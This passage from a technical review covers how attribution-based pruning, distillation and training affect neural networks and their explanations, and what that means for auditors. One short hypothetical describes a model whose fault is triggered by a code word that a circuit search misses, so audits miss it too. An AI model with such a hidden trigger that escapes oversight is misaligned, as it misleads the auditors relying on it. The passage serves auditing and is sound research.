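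Even a single replacement with a familiar name can be misread. In the hiring example, part-time work affects the score only because it indicates an applicant's sex. A manager who saw it in an explanation might assume that part-time workers had performed worse. The company deleted the column for sex, which would have explained the link.

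## Pruning a network's own parts by attribution

Component pruning, which deletes weights, neurons or attention heads, can change which inputs a network relies on even though it removes no inputs. Studies that use attribution scores to choose which parts to delete mostly measure how well the pruned network performs. Most of the evidence on how pruning affects later explanations comes from a simpler method that deletes the smallest weights.

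### How developers score a network's parts

Deleting the smallest weights needs no data, but it isn't an attribution method because it ignores what the network does with its inputs. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* that a neuron with large weights may remain inactive. A weight of 5 on a signal that is always 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.5 on a signal of 4 contributes 2, yet pruning by size would delete the second weight first. A method called Wanda ranks these two weights correctly because it multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it, but it does not check whether later layers use the result.

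Ablation does check this, because it measures the effect on the final output. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, score each attention head *h* as follows:

Δ(h) = average over (x, y) of [ L(f₋ₕ(x), y) − L(f(x), y) ]

Here f is the full model and f₋ₕ is the same model with the output of head *h* set to zero. Each x is a reasoning problem and y is its target output. The loss L is high when the model gives the target a low probability. If the average loss is 1.20 with all heads and 1.50 without head A, head A scores 0.30. If the loss is 1.19 without head B, head B scores −0.01, which means the model does slightly better without it. A few problems can cause very large jumps in loss, so the researchers split the problems into three or five groups and take the median of the groups' results.

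Ablation is slow. Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 1,024 heads, and the smallest problem set has 384 problems, so scoring every head on every problem takes about 393,000 runs.

A first-order Taylor estimate is much faster than ablation because, as with gradient scores for inputs, one backward pass covers every part. It multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to a part's output by how much removing the part would change that output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses such estimates instead of ablation to rank the connections inside a language model. The estimate assumes the loss changes in a straight line, so, like a gradient score, it can miss an important part when the slope is near zero.

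Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each neuron *j*, it divides the neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R(i←j) = (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × Rⱼ

In this formula, aᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to neuron *j*, zⱼ is the sum of everything neuron *j* receives, and Rⱼ is neuron *j*'s relevance. If neuron *j* has a relevance of 3 and receives 2 from one neuron and 4 from another, their shares are 1 and 2. A neuron's score is the sum of its shares from all the neurons it feeds, and a weight's score is the relevance that passes through it. Shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. With the same relevance of 3, if neuron *j* receives 5 and −4.9, the shares are 150 and −147.

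All these scores except weight size depend on the examples the developer uses to compute them. The developer can use general text to find the parts a language model rarely needs, or examples of one task to find the parts that task needs. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) uses task examples to make a different small model for each task. It adds up each neuron's scores over the examples and deletes the same share of neurons from every layer, without retraining.

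### Pruning half of a language model's weights

Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP with Wanda and weight size on three language models. They computed the LRP and Wanda scores on 128 passages of web text, deleted half the weights in each row of the weight matrices, and did not retrain the models. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks, and perplexity for the largest model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

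| Basis for pruning | TinyLlama accuracy | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 48.7% | 59.7% | 63.9% | 6.1 |
| Weight size | 41.4% | 51.3% | 38.8% | 206.8 |
| Wanda | 45.5% | 55.9% | 57.1% | 9.9 |
| LRP | 44.7% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 9.8 |

Pruning by LRP worked much better than pruning by weight size but slightly worse than Wanda, a simpler method that needs no backward pass. LRP improved with more text. TinyLlama's perplexity after LRP pruning fell from 11.85 with 128 passages to 11.35 with 8,192, below the 11.52 that Wanda reached with 128. Wanda's software ran out of memory above 1,024 passages.

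LRP also gave high scores to fewer weights than Wanda did on the same unpruned network. A network can therefore look more or less concentrated depending on the scoring method. An auditor checking whether pruning increased concentration has to use the same method before and after.

Sheth and colleagues combine ablation with weight size. They rescale the head scores to a range from 1 to 10, multiply each weight's size by its head's score, and delete the weights with the lowest results. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head gets 0.20, so it outranks a weight of 0.15 in the least important head. The feed-forward layers, which hold many of a language model's weights, have no heads, so their weights get the average score of the heads in the same layer.

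This method often did better than Wanda when the researchers deleted 10% or 20% of the weights. With 20% deleted, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for Wanda and 81.1% for the unpruned model. But it solved 65.4% of maths problems, compared with 72.1% for Wanda. With half the weights deleted, it solved only 0.5% of the maths problems and its perplexity rose to 428, which the researchers blame on the crude scores for feed-forward layers.

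Some of these differences may be noise. Wanda's accuracy on the maths problems, for instance, rose from 59.5% to 72.1% when the share of deleted weights increased from 10% to 20%. The researchers checked only the final answers, and they acknowledge that a pruned model could reach a correct answer through worse reasoning, which would matter to anyone who monitors the reasoning text.

### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

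*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that ablation scores can mislead when the developer measures the loss on the wrong words. The study covers four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. At each size, one model learned to reason by distillation from a larger model, and the other is an ordinary instruction-following model.

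Attribution scores based on the loss on the final answer carry little information about which heads the reasoning needs, because the reasoning usually states the answer before the model formally gives it. If the reasoning ends with "so 12 apples are left", the model can copy the 12. In all four models, the average loss on the answer was below 0.004, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99.6%. Removing most heads hardly changes such a low loss.

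Mishra pruned each model twice, once using scores from the answer and once using scores from the reasoning. Both versions lost the same number of heads. Mishra then tested them on at least 500 school maths problems.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer instead of the reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
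| 1.5B, not distilled | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| 7B, distilled | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| 7B, not distilled | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The loss is clear for both small models. They also failed to give an answer in a valid format in about 40% of cases after pruning by the answer, compared with less than 3% after pruning by the reasoning. For the larger models, the intervals are too wide to show whether it matters which of the two is used for pruning. Mishra ran the experiment on only three samples of scoring problems for these models, compared with five for the small ones.

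Scoring the answer after deleting the reasoning from the model's context did not help. On the two small models, it did 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than scoring the reasoning. Pruning by weight size did even worse, with accuracy of about 1% on the small distilled model.

Perplexity did not reliably reveal the damage. On the undistilled 7B model, the version pruned by the answer predicted the reasoning text slightly better than the other version, but its accuracy was 20.5 points lower. That accuracy difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a developer who checks only perplexity could release a model with damaged reasoning. Mishra did not test whether a monitor could still detect problems from the pruned models' written reasoning.

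### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Mishra also tried to score individual neurons in the feed-forward layers of the small distilled model, which has about 251,000 such neurons. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect the test could distinguish from rounding error. When Mishra scored the same neurons on each half of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06. The correlation was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

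The scores of single neurons did not add up to the score of their group. Mishra measured 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum of its members' separate effects was negative in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel each other out. Rounding error may also explain part of the mismatch, since most of the single effects were too small to measure reliably.

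Taylor estimates did not solve the problem. Their correlation with true ablation scores was 0.65 for single neurons, below the standard Mishra had set for using them. These results come from one family of models and one kind of task, but they suggest that an auditor should not rely heavily on a list of the most important single neurons in such a model, whereas scores for large groups or whole heads are more repeatable.

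Mishra tried to find the parts that serve reasoning in particular, which a developer might want to protect, by subtracting each part's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this difference raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance. Removing random groups raised it by less than 0.1, so the parts that mattered most for reasoning were largely the same ones that mattered for everything.

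### Concentration in distilled models

Scores based on the answer were much more concentrated in the distilled models. One head had 97% of the total score in the small distilled model and more than 99% in the large one, compared with 26% and 60% in the undistilled models. The same head ranked first in every sample of problems, and also when Mishra based the scores on the reasoning.

Before running the pruning test, Mishra predicted that more concentrated models would be harmed more by pruning by the answer, because it would keep the one dominant head and remove the others almost at random. Instead, the most concentrated model had the smallest loss and the least concentrated had the largest, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between concentration and loss. But this is based on only four models, two of which had very uncertain results. At each level of distillation, the larger model was also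 the more concentrated one, so the test cannot separate the effect of concentration from that of size.

A preliminary test shows that concentration is hard to interpret, because a model can depend heavily on a part that has a low score. Removing the dominant head alone cut accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the small distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the large one. But removing one randomly chosen head from the large model also cut accuracy by 45 points, even though almost all the weight in the answer scores was on the dominant head.

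### Saliency maps after compression

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* that compression can change an image network's saliency maps even when its predictions stay correct. A saliency map shows attribution scores as colours over an image. The researchers trained a VGG16 network to recognise objects in the Pascal VOC photographs and pruned it by weight size in two ways. In one version, they repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, retraining after each round, until 97% were gone. In the other, they removed 70% of the channels at once and then retrained the network. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across the whole image.

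The researchers made the maps with Grad-CAM, which combines the activity of the channels in a late layer, weighting each by its gradient. They compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The overlap score in the table is the chance that a random point on the object has a higher attribution than a random point off it. Both map measures include only images the network classified correctly.

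| Network | Prediction score | Overlap with object | Highest point lies on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 91.8 | 88.8% | 80.2% |
| 97% of weights deleted | 87.4 | 84.1% | 75.4% |
| 97% deleted, with map matching | 90.0 | 88.5% | 79.3% |
| 70% of channels deleted | 83.8 | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| 70% deleted, with map matching | 89.1 | 88.3% | 81.1% |

The maps of both pruned networks moved away from the objects. Maps from three other attribution methods, including LRP, changed in the same direction. Park and colleagues suggest that a smaller network has to rely on shortcuts that people can't easily interpret. The outlines can't confirm this, because they mark where the object is, not which pixels the network uses. A map that highlights the background is accurate if the pruned network does rely more on the background, and an auditor can then use it to spot the change, but the map is misleading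 if the network still relies on the object.

Map matching is the researchers' remedy. During retraining, they add a penalty for differences between the pruned network's map and the original network's map:

total loss = prediction loss + β × ‖ Mₛ/‖Mₛ‖ − Mₜ/‖Mₜ‖ ‖

Mₛ is the pruned network's map, Mₜ is the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The bars stand for a map's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Because each map is divided by its length, the penalty depends only on the relative sizes of its values. If the original map has values of 3 and 4 at two points, the penalty is zero for a pruned network with values of 6 and 8, and 0.28 times β for one with values of 4 and 3.

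Map matching restored most of the overlap and also improved the predictions. Park and colleagues have some evidence that the penalty changed what the network relies on, and not only its Grad-CAM maps. In a version of the network that they compressed by distillation, matching the Grad-CAM maps also improved the LRP maps, whose highest point lay on the object in 64% of images instead of 53%. A more direct test would be to cover the object or the background and measure how much each network's predictions changed.

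### Studies that found clearer maps

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found that pruning can also improve saliency maps. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the weights in a ResNet-18 network, starting with the smallest, and retrained it. Its accuracy on ten classes of photographs stayed between 83% and 86%. Attribution concentrated on fewer pixels, and the maps did better on ROAD, the test described earlier that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Plain gradients did best with 20% of the weights deleted, and integrated gradients with 50% to 70%.

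A pruned network's accuracy could fall faster because the network is more sensitive to missing pixels in general, so a faster fall doesn't prove that its attribution map is better.

The same researchers examined the network's internal concepts with CRAFT, a method that groups image patches by the activity they cause inside a network. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network's main concepts were clear, such as brightly coloured canopies against the sky. At 30% pruning, the groups began to mix parachutes with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant. Heavy pruning made the concepts harder to name, even though it improved one measure of the maps. The evidence on concepts is thin because the researchers judged them by eye and for only one class.

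In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned only 10% to 20% of the weights or channels in networks that recognise traffic signs. The pruned networks' attribution maps looked clearer to them and followed the outlines of pedestrians on the signs more closely. Most also did better on ROAD. But the measured concentration of attribution hardly changed when they pruned a trained network, and it fell in some networks pruned before training. The visual improvement may be real, but nobody tested whether the clearer maps helped people find a fault.

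Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, found that the effect of pruning depends on the type of network. They trained four networks on ImageNet and repeatedly deleted the smallest weights until almost none were left. They measured how much of each network's attribution fell on the object in Pascal VOC photographs. In two ResNet-family networks, light pruning (15% for one and 25.8% for the other) improved both accuracy and the attribution maps. Further pruning lowered accuracy, while the maps stayed about the same or improved. In a vision transformer, ViT-B-32, the integrated-gradients maps generally got worse with more pruning, while the attention maps stayed stable. Another transformer, Swin, had better Grad-CAM maps at some very high levels of pruning, but other measures did not improve consistently.

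Earlier results also conflict. Cassano and colleagues cite one study in which attribution moved from objects to the background as pruning increased, and another that found no significant link between pruning and interpretability. In the traffic-sign paper, Suwal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanxiao Tan deleted the neurons ranked least important without retraining the network. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations could collapse.

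Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, come closest to testing how pruning by attribution affects later explanations. They scored neurons in networks that classify medical images, using LRP, integrated gradients and DL-Backtrace, which their employer developed, and then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons. They describe the method as preserving transparency, but they report only accuracy and do not compare explanations before and after pruning. With 30% of neurons deleted, accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 6 points, depending on how they computed the scores. With 70% deleted, it fell by 38 to 40 points, although some vision transformers lost very little.

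| Study | What the researchers deleted | Share deleted | Measure of explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Smallest weights, or channels with the smallest weights | 97% of weights or 70% of channels | Overlap of maps with objects | Worse, but mostly restored by map matching |
| Suwal and colleagues, ten classes of photographs | Smallest weights | 10–70% | Concentration, ROAD, concepts judged by eye | Better maps, but mixed concepts from 30% |
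| Suwal and colleagues, traffic signs | Weights or channels, mainly by size | 10–20% | Concentration, ROAD, maps judged by eye | Clearer maps and better ROAD results, but no gain in concentration |
| Cassano and colleagues | Smallest weights | Up to nearly 100% | Share of attribution on the object | Depends on the network and the scoring method |
| Malik and colleagues | Neurons with the lowest attribution scores | 15–70% | None | Accuracy only |

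Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much the researchers pruned. Park and colleagues removed 97% of the weights and found worse maps, while the clearest improvements in the ResNet and traffic-sign networks came with light pruning. The studies also measured the maps differently, and a map can be concentrated on a few pixels that lie off the object or spread evenly over the whole object.

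The four studies that measured explanations did not prune by attribution score, so their results may not apply to networks pruned this way. For example, pruning by LRP could make LRP maps look cleaner only because it deletes the paths that carried small amounts of relevance. An auditor could guard against this by checking the pruned network with a different method, such as ablation.

### Deleting an unwanted behaviour

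Developers can also use attribution scores to find and delete the parts responsible for a particular fault. Hatefi and colleagues tried this on OPT-125M, a small language model. They computed each neuron's LRP score on ordinary text and on 93 prompts that led the model to write highly toxic replies. They then subtracted the second score from the first and deleted the neurons with the lowest results.

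Suppose neuron A scores 0.90 on ordinary text and 0.95 on toxic text, and neuron B scores 0.05 and 0.60. Subtracting the toxic score from the ordinary score gives −0.05 for A and −0.55 for B, so the method deletes B first. Neuron A matters more for toxic replies, but the model also needs it for ordinary text.

Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the affected layers, lowered the average toxicity of the replies without raising perplexity on ordinary text. The effect varied between prompts. In a similar experiment, deleting about 7,000 weights (0.03%) made the model repeat itself less. The researchers used the same prompts to choose what to delete and to measure the effect, so these results do not show how well the correction works on new prompts.

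Mishra's results do not rule out this kind of correction. They concern the effects of single neurons on reasoning, whereas Hatefi and colleagues deleted 100 neurons together. Toxicity may also be easier to separate from a model's other abilities. But an auditor should be cautious about treating any one of the 100 as a "toxicity neuron".

### Concepts that return after retraining

A correction may not last if the developer later retrains the model. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations, then tried to delete the concept of a place name. They ranked the neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half. This ranking is not an attribution score, because it measures what a neuron responds to rather than what it contributes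 to the output.

In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, pruning reduced the F1 score for labelling names from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. Before pruning, the last layer had the highest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the concept had moved two layers earlier, where the share was now highest, at 20%.

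Some neurons came to respond to the concept as well as to an old one. One neuron originally responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two passes of retraining, it responded most strongly to "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight passes, its top words again included "Bronze", along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The neuron's role would now be harder to name.

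Removing half of a network's neurons is likely to do damage in any case, so the fall to 0.034 does not prove that the deleted neurons were the ones that held the concept. In DistilGPT2, another small model, the same procedure lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The retraining data also contained labelled place names, which makes the recovery less surprising. The experiment shows that a model can quickly relearn a concept that its training rewards, but not that a deleted behaviour returns when the new training data are unrelated to it.

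The result still matters for audits because the model may represent a concept elsewhere after pruning and retraining. A detector that reads the activity of certain neurons in the last layer could then miss the concept, and the auditor would have to find it again and retest the detector. A developer who has deleted neurons to reduce toxicity should likewise measure toxicity again after any later training.

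### Pruning a network to understand it

Researchers also prune copies of a network to find out how it works, looking for a circuit, a small set of parts that can perform one task. A common test uses sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The researchers delete the parts that contribute least and check that the rest still produce the right name. Hatefi and colleagues found smaller circuits for this task with LRP than with gradients or neuron activity, especially when they deleted individual weights instead of whole neurons or heads.

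Pruning a network by fast attribution scores can remove parts that matter. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) describe attribution patching as fast but unfaithful to the full model. A slower alternative, edge pruning, uses training to learn which connections to keep. Their method narrows the search with attribution patching, then chooses the final circuit with edge pruning. It was 46% faster than the methods they compared it with, and its circuits were just as faithful.

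When the researchers asked for a very small circuit in the test with names, attribution patching deleted some heads that the combined method kept. These heads help stop the model from repeating the wrong name, "Tom". Someone who studied only the circuit without them might understand how the model copies a name but not how it chooses between the two names.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) presents a method that also learns which parts to keep, from whole blocks of the network down to single neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, some of the surviving heads in late layers copied the correct name, and others suppressed the repeated one. Researchers had already found the same roles by hand in GPT-2, so in this case pruning left parts that people could interpret.

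*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies attribution pruning to the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a separate model trained to express a network's computation in more readable units. The pruning comes before interpretation, so people or language models have fewer features to interpret.

These methods can make one task much easier to study without changing the network in use. But the circuit explains the full network only to the extent that the two behave alike, which researchers check on a limited set of examples. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports that larger models usually tolerated at least as much pruning as smaller ones, which suggests that large models contain spare parts for the same task. The full network may therefore use parts missing from the circuit.

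The choice of examples matters even more when an auditor is looking for a rare fault. Suppose a model gives the wrong name only when a sentence contains a certain code word. If none of the test sentences contains that word, the search can delete the parts responsible, and the circuit will then look sound even though the deployed model still has the fault.

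## Distillation and training guided by attributions

Developers can also build attribution scores into a model's training loss, either by training a student model to match a teacher's scores or by penalizing high scores on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. A related method masks low-scoring inputs during training.

### Copying a teacher's attributions

Ordinary distillation trains a student to give the same probabilities as its teacher. But two models can give the same probabilities for different reasons, so some developers add a term for the attributions:

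total loss = label error + α × difference in outputs + β × difference in attribution maps

Here α and β set the strength of each term. Methods differ mainly in the map they use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) traces the idea to attention transfer, which compares maps of where a layer in each network is most active. These maps are a rough form of attribution, because activity in one part of an image need not affect the output. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (Hernandez, Chang and Nordling, 2025) writes the extra term as ‖Aₛ − Aₜ‖², which compares scaled maps much as map matching did for pruned networks.

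*AD-KD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients instead. The method scores every word in the input for every possible answer, scales the scores in the same way, and trains the student to match them. On eight standard language tasks, a student with 66 million parameters averaged 83.4 points, compared with 81.6 with output-only distillation and 80.9 without a teacher. The teacher, with 110 million parameters, averaged 84.1. Wu and colleagues describe the attributions as the teacher's reasoning, but they did not plant a shortcut, so the higher average does not show that the student relied on the right words.

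Later methods feed the maps to the student as data. Hernandez and colleagues blend integrated-gradient maps into some of the training images. A student about a quarter of the teacher's size then reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.5% without distillation. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translation student that receives the teacher's maps through its attention mechanism. With the best kinds of map, its translations scored 20 to 30 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Some of this gain could come from leakage, if the maps contain information about the translation.

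### Birds on the wrong background

*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a student to match its teacher's attribution maps reduces reliance on a planted shortcut. The loss term for matching is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, so it is 0 when they have the same pattern. The training images were composite photographs that always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The teacher had already learned from human guidance to use the bird instead of the background. The researchers then tested the students on birds with the opposite background.

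| Student network | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, outputs and maps | Agreement with teacher, outputs only | Agreement with teacher, outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

Matching the maps raised every student's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, but all four still followed the background more often than the bird. They scored worse on these images than the 50% expected from guessing, and a student that always followed the background would score 0%. The teacher's own accuracy was at most 20.5 + 44.5 = 65%, because it disagreed with the first ConvNeXt student on 44.5% of the images.

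To measure explanation quality, the researchers used Pascal VOC photographs and a teacher trained to keep its attribution inside the boxes that people had drawn around objects. The share of attribution inside the boxes was 75.7% for the teacher, 60.1% for a student that copied only the teacher's outputs, and 71.1% for one that also copied its attribution maps. Copying the maps also raised the student's F1 score for recognising objects from 60.1 to 67.6. However, the teacher's maps covered the boxes poorly, with an overlap score of 21.3, and copying them lowered the student's overlap score from 31.6 to 24.8. Copying made the student's maps more like the teacher's on both measures, even though this worsened their overlap with the boxes.

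Output-only distillation also passes on some of this information. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that it made students' Grad-CAM maps more like the teacher's. But *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) reports that fine-grained attribution was worse under all five versions of distillation tested than in a student trained without a teacher.

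### Shortcuts from the teacher and from the data

A map-matching loss rewards agreement with the teacher's attribution map, whether or not the teacher relies on the right features. Suppose a teacher's attribution is 0.6 for the bird and 0.8 for the background. A student that copies this map has a map loss of 0. A student that uses only the bird has attributions of 1 and 0, so its cosine similarity to the teacher's map is 0.6 and its loss is 0.4. Training would push this better student towards using the background.

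Students do inherit faults when they copy a teacher's outputs. Ojha and colleagues report that an otherwise fair student can become biased by copying an unfair teacher. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that more data may not correct such errors, because the student is learning to reproduce them. In *Concept Distillation* (2023), where a student learns human-defined concepts from its teacher, the student's accuracy on digits with reversed colours fell as the teacher's bias increased. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) advises developers to remove the most easily identified shortcuts from the teacher's training data first, because these do the most harm. None of these experiments trained a student to match the attribution maps of a teacher with a known shortcut. The loss makes it likely that students would inherit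 faults through the maps too, but the size of this effect is unknown.

Distilling from a teacher that doesn't rely on the shortcut offers only limited protection against it. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled general image classifiers into students that recognise five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training images, a different one for each kind of bird, and used random digits in the test images. The teachers largely ignored the digits, as their accuracy shows.

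| Model | ResNet pair, no digits | ResNet pair, digit in every image | Transformer pair, no digits | Transformer pair, digit in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98.0% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Student, outputs only | 90.8% | 45.6% | 91.9% | 24.0% |
| Student, attention transfer | 91.3% | 52.0% | 93.3% | 24.3% |
| Student, SubDistill | 93.6% | 86.4% | 96.4% | 58.3% |

Guessing would give 20%. In training, a student could match the teacher's answers by reading the digit, without learning anything about birds. Attention transfer barely helped, perhaps because its maps record where a network is active but not what it detects there. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) introduces SubDistill, which matches more of the teacher's internal activity. It multiplies the activity by its effect on the task to find the parts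 that matter most, then trains the student to reproduce those parts.

Chormai and colleagues also used ablation to score each part of the image. When every training image contained digits, students trained by output-only distillation or by another internal matching method relied mainly on the corner, while the SubDistill student relied mainly on the bird. These scores were useful evidence partly because no student was trained to match them.

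Debiased teachers can also produce biased students. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, distilled language and image models that had learned to avoid shortcuts. Students generally agreed with their teachers on ordinary test data but often diverged on data where the shortcut failed. A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students of ordinarily trained teachers, a larger teacher increased the drop in performance on such data from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

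### Penalising the inputs a person has marked

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on inputs that a person considers irrelevant. For each training case *n* and input *d*, an annotation Aₙd is 1 if the person has marked the input and 0 otherwise. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is:

total loss = label error + λ × Σₙ Σd ( Aₙd × slopeₙd )²

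The slope is the gradient of the model's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to that input. If the slope is 3 for a marked pixel and 2 for an unmarked one, the penalty is λ × 3² = 9λ, because only marked pixels count. The input stays in the data, and the model can still use it if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Ross and colleagues prefer this to deletion because the person's marks may be wrong.

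Their main test used handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit in training, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had 80, but the shades were random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. In one case it misclassified a 7 as a 3, and both its gradients and LIME pointed to the patch. When the patches were marked, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

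In another test, the researchers made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top-middle pixels. Without the penalty, networks consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners for the penalty, the network learned the top-middle rule instead, and the largest gradients, which serve as the explanation, moved to those pixels. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules. Marking 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough to change the rule if every training batch contained some of them.

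The same loss can work without a person marking the inputs. The developer trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a new network to avoid them. On the digits with patches, the new network reached normal accuracy after one round, although some later networks relied on the patches again. Repeating the process produces a set of accurate models that make predictions for different reasons, which an expert can compare.

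### Masking low-scoring inputs during training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use a method closer to pruning. At each training step, they find the inputs with the lowest gradients in each case and mask them, for instance by giving pixels random values. The network then has to give similar answers for the full input x and the masked input x̃:

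total loss = label error + λ × D( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match. The masking happens only in training, so the finished network still receives every input. On CIFAR-10, it increased the time for each pass through the data from 24 to 75 seconds.

The resulting saliency maps looked cleaner, with most gradients close to zero. On film reviews, removing the words with the highest gradient scores lowered the model's confidence by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042. On artificial time series with known informative inputs, however, five of six scoring methods became less precise for a transformer.

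The film-review results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because training taught the model to keep its answer when low-scoring words are removed, and the test that keeps only the high-scoring words measures almost the same thing.

Ismail and colleagues tested explanation quality but not reliance on a planted shortcut, and their method has no obvious way to remove one. A time stamp with a high gradient would stay unmasked at every step, and the network would learn to give the same answer with less of the lung visible. The saliency map might then look cleaner because the network relied more on the stamp. An auditor could still see the stamp on the map, since the method does not train the network to give any particular input a low score.

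### Why a training target is weaker evidence

A low attribution score for a marked input is informative if the model wasn't trained to produce it, but after training with a penalty on such scores, it may mean only that the penalty worked for the training cases and the scoring method used in the loss.

A gradient penalty applies only at the training points. Suppose a marked input x is 0 or 1 in every training image, and the model's output is 3x² − 2x³. The slope is 6x(1 − x), which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero. But changing x from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients would give x a score of 1, because they average the slopes between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that gradients can be close to zero far from a model's decision boundary.

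*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the slopes in a region around each training point. In the example, the slope at x = 0.1 is 0.54, so this penalty would detect the dependence. The method reduced shortcut reliance more than earlier methods on all the datasets tested, with only 20% of the training examples marked.

A wider region does not solve the problem of correlated inputs. Suppose a model diagnoses cancer from two features of an X-ray, a time stamp and the image's brightness. Half the images come from a cancer centre, which stamps every image, and half from a general hospital, which stamps none. The diagnosis is cancer for 90% of the centre's images and 10% of the hospital's. Brightness is high in 95% of the centre's images and 5% of the hospital's, and has no other link to the diagnosis.

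We code each feature and the diagnosis as +1 or −1, and fit a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus λ × (weight on the stamp)². With this coding, each weight's absolute value equals the input's average absolute SHAP score.

| Penalty λ | Weight on stamp | Weight on brightness | Gap in average output between the two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
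| 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
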